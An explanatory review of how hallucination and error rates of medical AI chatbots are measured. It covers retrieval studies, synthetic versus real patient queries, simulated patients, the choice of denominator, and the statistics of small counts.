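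In the prescription study, the close match is part of the task, because a hospital pharmacy knows which drugs are on a prescription and can look up the right insert every time. This advantage should carry over to everyday use, but it would weaken where many drugs are missing from the database, which had 583 entries and did not cover the hospital's whole list of medicines.

RadSaFE-200 uses multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't test whether a model invents details in free text, and it counts high-risk errors, which are not the same as hallucinations. Those counts depend on one radiologist's labels, and a second radiologist agreed on whether an option was high-risk only about 60% of the time. A better search or a different collection might close more of the gap. Still, all 34 models made fewer high-risk errors with clean evidence, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on the choice of model.

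The style of the questions also affects the search. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) found relevant evidence for 46% of 104 radiology questions, but for 74% of 65 radiology board exam questions. They think the exam's standard phrasing made matching documents easier to find. Clinicians' everyday questions may be harder to match than either set. Even with relevant evidence, the models answered about a fifth of the questions in the first set wrongly.

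Questions drawn directly from the documents are easier still. *Enhancing LLM Performance with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test by the radiology resident Dane Weinert and colleagues of a system that searched about 3,600 journal articles. For 24 questions taken directly from those articles, the system found the right article 21 times. Across the whole test, retrieval clearly helped two of the five models and made little or no difference to the other three.

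Exams set independently of the collection suggest how much good documents can help when the questions don't match them so closely. In *Feasibility of retrieval-augmented generation for large language models with Japanese input*, GPT-4o answered questions from Japanese certification exams in radiotherapy and radiology, with and without access to 32 textbooks and guidelines. Access raised its score on the medical physicists' exam from 77.0% to 84.6%. This cut wrong answers by about a third, which is useful but far from eliminating them.

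### Weak baselines

The baseline in the contrast-media study was Llama without retrieval, which the radiologist ranked last in 86% of cases. The three cloud models had no hallucinations, so a comparison with any of them would have shown no reduction.

Llama was still a reasonable baseline for Wada and colleagues' question, because some hospitals cannot send patient data to an outside company and must choose between a local model with retrieval and one without. The fall from 8% to 0% is largely irrelevant to a hospital that can use a cloud model.

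In the cancer study, the large reduction comes from comparing the website-based chatbots with chatbots that had no documents. Many people would otherwise search the web, so the Google chatbots are arguably a better baseline. On the 31 covered questions, each model made only one or two fewer errors with the cancer website than with Google (none versus two for GPT-4, and two versus three for GPT-3.5). The difference was larger on the uncovered questions, where the website-based chatbots declined to answer and the Google ones made 6 and 11 errors.

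Stronger models generally gain less from retrieval. Wind, Sopa and colleagues tested 25 models on 104 questions, using a multi-step search method of their own. The small model Ministral-8B rose from 47% correct to 66%, but the six largest models showed no statistically significant improvement as a group. OpenAI's o3, for example, went from 86% to 88%. GPT-5 rose from 82% to 88% and DeepSeek-V3 from 76% to 86%, so some large models may have benefited, but the test had too few questions to establish gains of that size.

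Kim, Sohn and colleagues saw a similar pattern on standard medical question sets. On MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, GPT-4o scored 92.2% without documents and did worse with ordinary retrieval, however many passages it received. When they rewrote the search queries and filtered out irrelevant passages, Llama 3.1 8B improved by up to 9 points there, while GPT-4o did not improve. Both models gained on harder question sets. This suggests that retrieval helps most where a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Even a strong model may not know a hospital's own protocols or a drug approved last month.

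The three hallucination studies tested retrieval on weaker models than o3 or GPT-5, so their reductions may not hold for a current one.

### What the three studies establish

The prescription study has the firmest result. The same model reviewed the same real prescriptions with and without package inserts, and the inserts removed hallucinations on 33 prescriptions while adding one. This is good evidence that looking up the right document makes a small model more accurate about drug doses and uses, at least in one hospital.

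Liu and colleagues also tested the system with two junior pharmacists. The pharmacists caught 55% of the inappropriate prescriptions on their own and 98% with the system. They dismissed 10 of its 15 false alarms and accepted the other five. They never used the version without the inserts, so the study doesn't show how much of their improvement came from the inserts and how much from having any AI help.

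People can benefit directly from retrieved documents. Wind, Sopa and colleagues had a radiologist answer their 104 questions unaided, then again with the reports the system had compiled for the models. The radiologist's score rose from 53 correct to 71. Part of that gain may have come from seeing the questions a second time, but the result suggests that a search can be useful even if its results are imperfect.

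In the cancer study, both chatbots that answered from the website declined all 31 questions the site did not cover, while the same models without documents answered every one and got about a third wrong. Refusing such questions is probably the right choice for a public cancer service, provided that the chatbot directs people to someone who can help. GPT-4 also refused nine questions that the site did cover, which would be harder to justify to the people who asked them.

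The contrast-media study supports only the narrower claim that retrieval made a small local model's advice better in the radiologist's judgement, though still slightly worse on average than GPT-4o mini's. Wada and colleagues did not add retrieval to any of the cloud models, so a hospital that already uses one can't tell from this study whether the 66 passages would improve that model's advice.

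## How synthetic queries differ from real ones

A synthetic query usually states the relevant facts clearly and contains no mistaken beliefs. Real patients forget to mention symptoms, describe them vaguely or ask about the wrong problem. Most of these differences make real queries harder, so an error rate measured on synthetic queries is probably too low. The size of the underestimate depends on the model and on what the test left out.

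### People using chatbots: 95% to 34%

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues compared how well models diagnosed written cases on their own with how well people did with the models' help. Their randomised trial had 1,298 adult participants in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones and pneumonia, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Bean and colleagues counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the four doctors' list.

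The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, each running a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Most people did two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

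When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

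Some of the loss happened before the model answered. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 people had left important information out of their first message, and only seven of them supplied more later. Across all the conversations, the three models named a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, well below their scores on the full text.

The rest of the loss came later, when participants didn't use the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

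A single detail in a query can change a model's advice. In a scenario about bleeding around the brain, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told the first to seek emergency care and the second to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, the classic warning sign of such a bleed, though Bean and colleagues present the difference in advice as inconsistency.

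Doctors wrote the trial's scenarios, so it had real users but not real patients. The participants were not in pain or frightened, and they had just read a description of their symptoms. A real patient might leave out more, or might know their own symptoms better than a stranger's. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on benchmarks but say it is unclear whether the people using them would do better.

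### How much of the fall comes from the queries

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses Bean and colleagues' data to divide the fall into steps.

| Condition | Relevant condition identified | Fall from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full scenario, in one message | 95% | |
| Participants' own description, in one message | 83% | 12 points |
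| Participants' own description, over several turns | 64% | 19 points |
| Participants give the final answer | 34% | 30 points |

About half of the fall, 31 points, comes from the queries and the conversation, which a better benchmark could reproduce. The other 30 points come from what people did with the answers, which Raman and colleagues argue no benchmark can measure. They propose that benchmark designers write down their assumptions so that hospitals can test them in stages.

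The drop in accuracy attributed to each change depends on the order in which the researchers made the changes. Suppose they had first given the models the doctors' full scenario over several turns. The models would still have received every fact, so accuracy might have fallen only from 95% to 90%. Switching to the participants' own descriptions would then have lowered it to 64%. In this hypothetical case, the extra turns would account for 5 points instead of 19, and the participants' descriptions for 26 instead of 12.

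The order matters because the changes interact. A long conversation causes a larger drop if important facts are missing from it. The first two steps add up to 31 points in either order, but only if the participants' decisions come last. If people had made their decisions after reading a model's reply to the full scenario, the drop from that step might have been larger or smaller than 30 points. Raman and colleagues call the split approximate and say the numbers may not apply elsewhere.

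These percentages also measure whether someone identified a condition, not whether the model hallucinated. If a model's response to a person with gallstones is to rest and see a doctor if the pain continues, the response misses the condition but contains no false statement. The fall from 95% to 34% can't be converted into a hallucination rate, but it does show that testing a model on complete written cases can miss most of the failures that occur when people use it.

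### Missing information

Many written cases provide all the facts needed for a diagnosis from the start. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model has to request them. They used 2,400 real emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymized hospital records. Each patient had one of four abdominal diseases, such as appendicitis. The model started with the patient's history and could request examinations, laboratory tests and scans.

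Accuracy was 11 to 13 percentage points lower than when the models received everything at once. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy, for example, fell from 58.8% to 45.5%. The models also tried to use tools that did not exist about once for every two to five patients.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The database's rules barred Hager and colleagues from sending records to OpenAI or Google, so they tested only Llama 2 and models derived from it. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, a larger test published in November 2026, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (including Hager) report that newer models correctly diagnosed 82% to 90% of the old cases when given full information. On 10,000 cases covering 19 diseases, where the models had to request the information, they got 51% to 88% right.

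The strongest model in the second test, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 88.7% with full information and 87.9% when it had to ask for information. The smallest model, Qwen3.5 2B, fell from 82.0% to 51.3%. The two tests used different cases, so the gaps do not come only from the need to gather information. The second test gave the models a list of possible diagnoses, which doctors do not have.

MIRA, an AI agent that can order tests and prescribe treatment in a simulated hospital, was tested on the same database. It diagnosed patients more accurately than the physicians it was compared with, according to *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records*, an announcement from EKFZ for Digital Health, the centre that developed MIRA. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* adds that the test had more than 500 emergency cases and that a second AI agent played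 the patient.

Good current models can therefore find information that is in a record, but doctors had already decided what to examine and write down. Schwethelm and colleagues note that discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, may leave out distracting observations and the uncertainty at the time. So even a test on real records can be tidier than the original consultation. *Hx2Dx* (2026), which had seven models take the history and choose the tests, still found them weaker at gathering evidence than at interpreting it. Its cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and were often unusual, so the scores may not apply to routine care.

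The effect also depends on which fact is missing. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), leaving out important normal findings lowered the accuracy of the models' first-choice diagnosis by only about 2% to 3%. Leaving out the sudden onset of a headache can matter far more.

Retrieval can't supply a fact about the patient that nobody has recorded, so missing information can raise the error rate and shrink the relative reduction. In the earlier invented example, the rate fell from 8% to 2%, a 75% reduction. If both systems also guessed wrongly about missing patient details in another 4% of answers, the rates would be 12% and 6%. The absolute reduction would still be 6 points, but the relative reduction would be only 50%.

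### Vague and emotional wording

Patients' wording can change a model's answer even if the medical facts stay the same. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared models with clinicians on triage, the decision about what care a patient needs. On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' standard answer 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual clinicians. After the researchers rewrote the messages in a more colourful tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by about 16. The clinicians' accuracy fell much less.

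The comparison included only cases in which most physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the rewriting, so the new wording should not have changed the answer. GPT-4o's score on the clean messages did not reveal the problem. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may be steadier.

Small changes to the researchers' own instructions also affected accuracy. When Hager and colleagues asked for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis", changes in accuracy on individual diseases ranged from a 7-point gain to a loss of almost 11 points. Unusual wording therefore does not always make a model worse, but it makes a single test result less reliable.

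Wording can also affect what a retrieval system finds. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared synthetic and real queries for a non-medical system that covered topics such as class schedules and exam deadlines. The synthetic queries were detailed, while real users often typed a single phrase. A short phrase gives the search less to match, and a misspelt drug name might lead it to the wrong passage. The prescription system described earlier avoids this problem because it looks drugs up by code.

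### False premises

Test questions usually have sound premises, while patients sometimes ask for help with a plan they should not follow. For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 real questions of this kind from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer medical questions. Each time, the clinician had corrected the patient's assumption instead of simply answering the question.

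One example, altered to protect privacy, is a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin and has a red, injured toe. She thinks there is a splinter in it and asks how to take it out. Foot infections can quickly become serious in people with diabetes, so she needs to see a doctor urgently. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, but then explained how to remove it.

Sambara and colleagues tested five models on 100 of the questions. They counted how often a model corrected at least one false assumption and how often it went along with the question anyway. A response could do both. They then repeated the test with passages retrieved from medical sources.

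| Model | Corrected an assumption, without retrieval | Corrected an assumption, with retrieval | Went along, without retrieval | Went along, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 75% | 73% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 69% | 60% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 43% | 74% | 52% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 36% | 74% | 43% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 67% | 80% | 63% |

Retrieval made every model less likely to accept a question's false assumption, but also less likely to correct it. Even when the researchers told the models which assumptions were false, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, accepted them in 33% of the questions. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its judgements matched physicians' in 93% of a sample.

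A hallucination count could miss many of these failures. The instructions for removing a splinter may be accurate, so an assessor looking only for false statements would find none. The same response would count as an error under a definition that includes unsafe advice.

False premises can also matter when they are uncommon. The 1,103 questions were about 3% of the 33,090 forum exchanges that Sambara and colleagues screened. If 3% of a clinic's queries had false premises and a model answered 70% of those without correcting the premise, that would add about two bad answers per 100 queries, as many as the new system in the invented example produced in total. The 3% is approximate, because the researchers discarded some cases that lacked context and people may write differently to a chatbot than on a forum.

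Questions that researchers generate can't provide such an estimate. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) also tests false assumptions, but a language model wrote its questions and the researchers selected difficult ones, so they show a weakness but not how often patients encounter it.

How a patient states a false belief may also matter. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), GPT-4o handled missing details in exam questions fairly well but was less accurate when the prompt included someone's wrong opinion, stated confidently. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, treat false claims and everyday wording as separate risks because testing for one gives little information about the other.

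### Conversations and simulated patients

*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) examined 18,707 consumer health queries from six benchmarks and found that 91.9% were single-turn, with no follow-up messages. Further turns can lower the error rate if the model asks for missing facts, but they can also raise it. In two of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details.

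Conversations with real people are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers have a second model play the patient. Bean and colleagues did this with their own scenarios, using GPT-4o as the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for real participants, and chose the right action 57.3% of the time.

The simulated patients also failed to show which scenarios people would find difficult. Their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to the real participants' scores. When choosing what to do, they varied less than people did. Each scenario was run ten times with each model, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong.

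More recent models have the same limitation. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models with real people on psychiatric questionnaires. Among respondents with the same total score, real people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the simulated patients'. On most questionnaires, the simulated patients reported nearly every symptom at a middling level. Larger models and more detailed patient descriptions reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

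Studies of customer service suggest why tests with simulated users are easier. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), AI agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated users gave all the relevant information at the start and stayed patient when the agent made mistakes. When GPT-4o simulated the user, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of real people's. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite expressions in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and 19.9% of real users' messages. Patients differ from customers, but they also forget things and get frustrated.

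Researchers often check simulated patients by asking people whether the replies look real, and the replies usually pass. Participants in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026) did worse than chance at identifying replies written by GPT-4o. Two senior physicians who reviewed 32 conversations for *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) found the simulated patients plausible and consistent with the records.

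Simulated patients can each sound real but be unrealistic as a group. For example, all 100 in a set might mention the sudden headache that many people would forget. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), researchers made a simulated patient describe symptoms more vaguely. Three physicians preferred the vaguer version in 46.3% of comparisons and the original in 24.4%. But the physicians agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict, so such ratings are also a weak guide to realism.

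### The mix of cases

The mix of queries can make real use easier or harder than a test. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, the synthetic queries were spread across the whole document collection, while real users kept asking about the same few pages. A system that returned the five most popular pages for every question would have included the right one for 54.5% of real queries but only 23.3% of synthetic ones. If a clinic's patients mostly ask a few common questions, a system might do better there than on a test designed to cover every subject.

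Nearly half of the real queries needed either live information or a refusal. Questions generated from the documents never test either case. In a hospital, such a query might be a question about today's waiting time.

In the Japanese cancer study, GPT-4 with Google results hallucinated on 13% of questions. The trusted website did not cover half of the questions in the study. If it had left only one in ten uncovered, the same error rates for covered and uncovered questions would have given an overall rate of about 8%.

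*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* reports that 72.7% of the benchmark queries were low-risk and 89.0% concerned adults. An emergency department or a children's hospital would have a very different mix, so the average error rate on such a benchmark would be a poor guide to the error rate in either.

### Queries drafted by a related model

Test cases drafted by a model may favor other models from the same developer. Related models probably learn from similar data, so the kind of case one typically produces may be easy for another. This would make the measured error rate too low for those models and could distort comparisons with others.

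The evidence for this is indirect. Haider and colleagues generated consultations using four chatbots from three companies, and the cases often repeated familiar material. High blood pressure and diabetes were the most common conditions, and 24 of the 40 patients received antibiotics. All four chatbots wrote only female patients, so using a different company's model to draft the cases may not make them much more varied.

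In the contrast-media study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted the cases, and the tested models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, smaller models from the same families. All three cloud models tested had zero hallucinations, so the hallucination count could hardly have shown whether models do better on cases written by their own family. A better test would have models from two families each write a set of cases and then answer both sets.

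A family advantage also can't explain the study's fall from 8% to 0%, because Llama answered the same cases with and without retrieval. Similar wording in the cases and the passages that the system searched might explain part of the fall, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped draft both. If the wording was similar, the right passage would have been easier to find than with a clinician's own question, and only the version with retrieval would have benefited.

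## What is counted, and what small counts can show

According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of AI-written medical summaries, published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The rates differ partly because the studies used different models and records, and partly because they counted different units. The lowest figure matches one from Asgari and colleagues, which is a percentage of sentences. The percentage of notes with at least one error would be many times higher.

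### Sentences, notes and cases

Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations in a public dataset. They ran 25 transcripts through 18 configurations, mostly different prompts and workflows, which produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Doctors compared each sentence with its transcript and found that 191 (1.47%) were unsupported.

The average note had 29 sentences, so each sentence's small risk adds up. If every sentence has the same chance p of containing a hallucination, and errors occur independently, the chance that a note of n sentences contains at least one is

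1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1.47% of sentences contain an error, and errors occur independently, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853^30 = 0.36).

The true share of affected notes could be lower, because several errors may fall in the same note. One configuration, in which the model listed the facts in the transcript before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in just 25 notes. The 1.47% is also an average over very different runs, and no single system had that rate. In one run clinicians wrote the notes, in another the model revised notes that already contained errors, and a third used a different dataset.

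Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, counted by document instead. They had GPT-4 summarise the doctor's note from each of 100 randomly sampled visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. They found at least one hallucination in 42% of the summaries, at least one omission in 47%, and no errors of any kind in 33%.

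The 42% looks almost 30 times as bad as Asgari and colleagues' 1.47%, but the number of hallucinations per document was similar.

| | Asgari and colleagues | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published hallucination rate | 1.47% of sentences | 42% of summaries |
| Hallucinations | 191 | 48 |
| Documents | 450 | 100 |
| Hallucinations per document | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Even these last figures are not strictly comparable. Williams and colleagues put statements that contradicted the doctor's note in a separate category, inaccuracies, which they found in 10% of summaries, while Asgari and colleagues counted contradictions as hallucinations. But 15 of the 48 hallucinations in the emergency summaries arose because the model filled in words blacked out to protect privacy. A hospital using its own complete notes would not have that problem. Many of the others were follow-up instructions that suited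 the patient but were not in the note. Without these two kinds of error, 47% of the summaries would have been error-free.

The choice of unit also matters for omissions. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, there were 3.8 omissions and 0.42 hallucinations per note, a ratio of nine to one. The reported omission rate, 3.45%, is only a little more than twice the hallucination rate because they divided the 1,712 omissions by the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, and the hallucinations by the much smaller number of sentences in the notes.

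The unit counted can also determine whether a new method appears to work. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested versions of OpenManus, an AI agent, on 214 simulated cases. It counted invented patient statements and invented measurements, some of which were blocked by a second model that screened the output.

| What is counted | Original agent | Modified agent | Relative reduction |
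|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 728 | 461 | 37% |
| Cases with at least one hallucination | 208 | 205 | 1% |
| Cases in which an unblocked hallucination affected the diagnosis | 149 | 77 | 48% |

All three reductions are correct. The middle one is tiny because nearly every case had several hallucinations, so removing one or two from a case still leaves others. The last row matters most to a doctor, and it is still 36% of cases after the improvement.

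An average hallucination rate doesn't show how errors are distributed across records. In *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, the mean rate was 2.35% of the generated text, but only 28 of 327 records (8.56%) contained any hallucination. The average in those 28 records must have been about 27%. A nurse using this system would mostly see clean records and occasionally one in which about a quarter of the content was unsupported. Errors concentrated in this way may be easier to notice than one wrong word in every record.

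### Severity

Asgari and colleagues called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. By this standard, 44% of the hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. They conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. This is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations.

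In the emergency summaries, omissions also had more potential for harm on average. A physician scored each of GPT-4's errors from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death), and the mean was 0.67 for omissions and 0.42 for hallucinations. The two studies differ on which kind of error is worse, but in both, counting only hallucinations would miss most of the potential harm.

The mean score per error was 0.57, which Williams and colleagues describe as a low potential for harm. Their categories add up to 122 errors in 100 summaries, so the average total per summary was about 0.70. A mean can also be low despite rare, serious errors. For example, nine harmless errors and one with a score of 6 would average 0.6, close to the study's result.

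Three errors scored 4 or more, meaning at least a potential for permanent harm. Two were omissions. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke response, and another a measurement of pressure inside the eye. The third, a hallucination, scored 6. The model filled a blacked-out part of the note with a diagnosis of vertigo, probably due to a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. The most dangerous hallucination in the study may therefore have been a side effect of removing private details from the notes.

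A comparison between a model and human writers has to use the same severity threshold for both. Asgari and colleagues write that their best configurations made fewer errors per note than people do. Their figure for people, from earlier research, is one error and four omissions per note, not graded by severity, while their figures for the model include only major errors. One of the best configurations made 10 major omissions in 25 notes, or 0.4 per note, but it also made 74 minor ones. Together that is 3.4 omissions per note, not far below the four for people. In the run where clinicians wrote the notes, they hallucinated slightly more than the model and omitted less.

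Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product used the original prompts. Their paper gives the counts needed for these calculations, which many other papers do not.

### Questions asked and questions answered

A system can avoid hallucinations by abstaining, or declining to answer. A chatbot that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. How much abstention lowers the published rate depends on whether researchers divide the errors by the number of questions asked or the number answered.

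The difference is large in the Japanese cancer study, in which Nishisako and colleagues put 62 questions to six chatbots.

| Documents | Model | Hallucinations per question asked | Hallucinations per question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer website | GPT-4 | 0 of 62 (0%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| Cancer website | GPT-3.5 | 2 of 62 (3%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| Google results | GPT-4 | 8 of 62 (13%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
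| Google results | GPT-3.5 | 14 of 62 (23%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |
| None | GPT-4 | 23 of 62 (37%) | 23 of 62 (37%) |
| None | GPT-3.5 | 25 of 62 (40%) | 25 of 62 (40%) |

With Google results, GPT-4 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 because it answered fewer questions. It therefore seems clearly better when measured by errors per question asked, but the two models are almost equal in errors per answer.

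GPT-4 without documents answered all 31 questions that the cancer website did not cover, and hallucinated in 11 of its answers (35%). With Google results, it answered only 16 of them and hallucinated in six (38%). The search made the chatbot answer less often, but there is no sign that it made the answers more reliable. The comparison is inexact because the 16 questions may have been harder or easier than the rest.

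Nishisako and colleagues mostly calculate hallucination rates per question asked, including in one analysis they describe as based on the 256 answers. In that analysis, the rates are 2% for the website chatbots, 18% for the Google chatbots and 39% for those without documents. Dividing by answers instead would give 4%, 28% and 39%.

The rate per question asked is the chance that someone who consults the chatbot will receive false information. The rate per answer is the chance that a given answer is wrong, which matters to someone deciding whether to believe it. Neither rate measures what users lose when they get no answer.

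One way to weigh refusals against hallucinations is to give each answer without a hallucination 1 point, each refusal 0 and each hallucination −c. On the 62 questions, GPT-4 with the cancer website scores 22, and GPT-4 without documents scores 39 − 23c, which is lower if c is more than 0.74. So GPT-4 is better with the website if a false answer about cancer does at least as much harm as a good one does good. GPT-3.5 with the website scores 28 − 2c, which is higher than 22 if c is less than 3. GPT-4 with the website, which had no hallucinations, is therefore the best of the six chatbots only if a false answer is more than three times as bad as a good one is useful. Many doctors might well think it is, but the hallucination rate alone doesn't show which chatbot is best.

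This calculation counts vague answers as good and every refusal as equally harmless. It also depends on the researchers' decision that half of the questions would have no answer on the website.

The denominator can make error rates differ even when the number of errors is the same. Hasnain, Aurangzeb and colleagues (2025), in *AI in conjunctivitis research*, asked two chatbots, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, for 30 references each. DeepSeek gave 30 and ChatGPT gave 15. Each list had two fake references, so the published hallucination rates are 7% for DeepSeek and 13% for ChatGPT, and the paper calls DeepSeek more reliable. Supplying only half the references requested is a different fault from inventing them. If both chatbots were equally likely to invent a reference, a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than half the time. Each list also came from a single prompt, so another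 attempt might have reversed the result.

### What zero errors can show

A system that sometimes hallucinates can still complete a test without doing so. If it hallucinates on a proportion p of cases, the chance of no hallucinations in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. With a true rate of 2%, the chance of none in 100 cases is 13% (0.98^100 = 0.13), and with a true rate of 1%, it is 37%.

Statisticians turn this around to find the highest true rate that is reasonably compatible with a count of zero. A common choice is the rate at which zero errors would have only a 5% chance:

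(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the "rule of three", the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% after 100 cases without an error, or about 1% after 300.

Papers more often give a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated to include the true rate in at least 95% of studies. It usually allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end. With zero errors in n cases, the upper limit is then about 3.7/n, and the exact figure for 100 cases is 3.6%. The intervals below use this method, called the exact method, unless another is named.

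The zero for GPT-4 with the cancer website can therefore mean three things:

| Denominator | Result | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 0 of 62 | 5.8% |
| Questions the website covered | 0 of 31 | 11.2% |
| Questions answered | 0 of 22 | 15.4% |

The last row is the relevant one for someone reading a single answer from this chatbot. The study's results are compatible with hallucinations in about one answer in seven, although the true rate may be far lower.

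Other reports of zero hallucinations have similar limits. The review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* found that only two of its 11 studies had measured hallucinations or errors. One of those two reported no fabricated responses to 60 questions from caregivers, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.0%. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* reported no hallucinations in 36 English and 36 Chinese answers from a more recent model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, so the true rate in each language could be as high as 9.7%.

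The same paper found no statistically significant differences between its models. With groups this small, that is weak evidence that the models are equally good. If one model makes no errors in 36 answers, another has to make at least six (17%) for the difference to be significant on the usual tests. A model that hallucinated in one answer out of ten would probably not differ significantly from one that made no errors.

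### Eight errors against none

In the contrast-media study, Llama hallucinated in 8 of 100 cases without retrieval and in none with it. The 95% confidence intervals are 3.5% to 15% without retrieval and 0% to 3.6% with it. Both rates are uncertain, but the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

The two systems answered the same cases, so the comparison is paired. Only cases in which exactly one system fails give information about which is better. There were eight such cases, and the system without retrieval failed in all of them.

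If retrieval made no difference, either system would have been equally likely to be the one that failed. The chance of all eight failures coming from the system without retrieval would then be (1/2)^8 = 1/256. Doubling this to include an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of 2/256, or about 0.008. If retrieval had no effect, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100 such studies.

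Wada and colleagues used two tests designed for separate groups of cases and got p-values of 0.012 and 0.0068. The conclusion is the same here, but in other studies the wrong test can hide a real difference or exaggerate a weak one.

The p-value shows that retrieval very probably helped on cases like these, but not by how much. The published reduction is 100%, but a true fall from 8% to 2%, a 75% reduction, would also produce a count of zero in 13% of such tests. The confidence intervals account only for chance in the choice of cases, treating the 100 cases as a random sample from a larger supply written in the same way. A radiology department's actual questions are not part of that supply, so no calculation from these 100 cases can show how the system would do on them.

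The prescription study supports a better estimate of the size of the reduction because it used a random sample of real prescriptions. Liu and colleagues report that 33 prescriptions had hallucinations only without the package inserts, one only with them, and nine both ways. From these counts, the 95% confidence interval is about 10 to 20 percentage points for the published absolute reduction of 15 points, about 58% to 86% for the relative reduction of 76%, and 2.3% to 8.5% for the remaining hallucination rate of 4.7%. A hospital with similar prescriptions can plan with these figures. The first two ranges could not have been calculated from the totals alone, which were 42 prescriptions with hallucinations without the inserts and 10 with them.

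### How many cases are enough

For some uses, a hospital might want a rate of dangerous errors below 0.1%, or one in 1,000. To show this with 95% confidence, it would need 3,000 cases without a single such error, by the rule of three (3/0.001 = 3,000). If one error turned up, it would need about 4,700 cases. If two doctors each spent five minutes per answer, as in the earlier example, reading 3,000 answers would take them 500 hours in total.

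Comparing two systems can take even more cases. For two separate groups, the approximate number needed in each is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true hallucination rates. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling a rate of 2% from one of 1% takes 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 cases per group.

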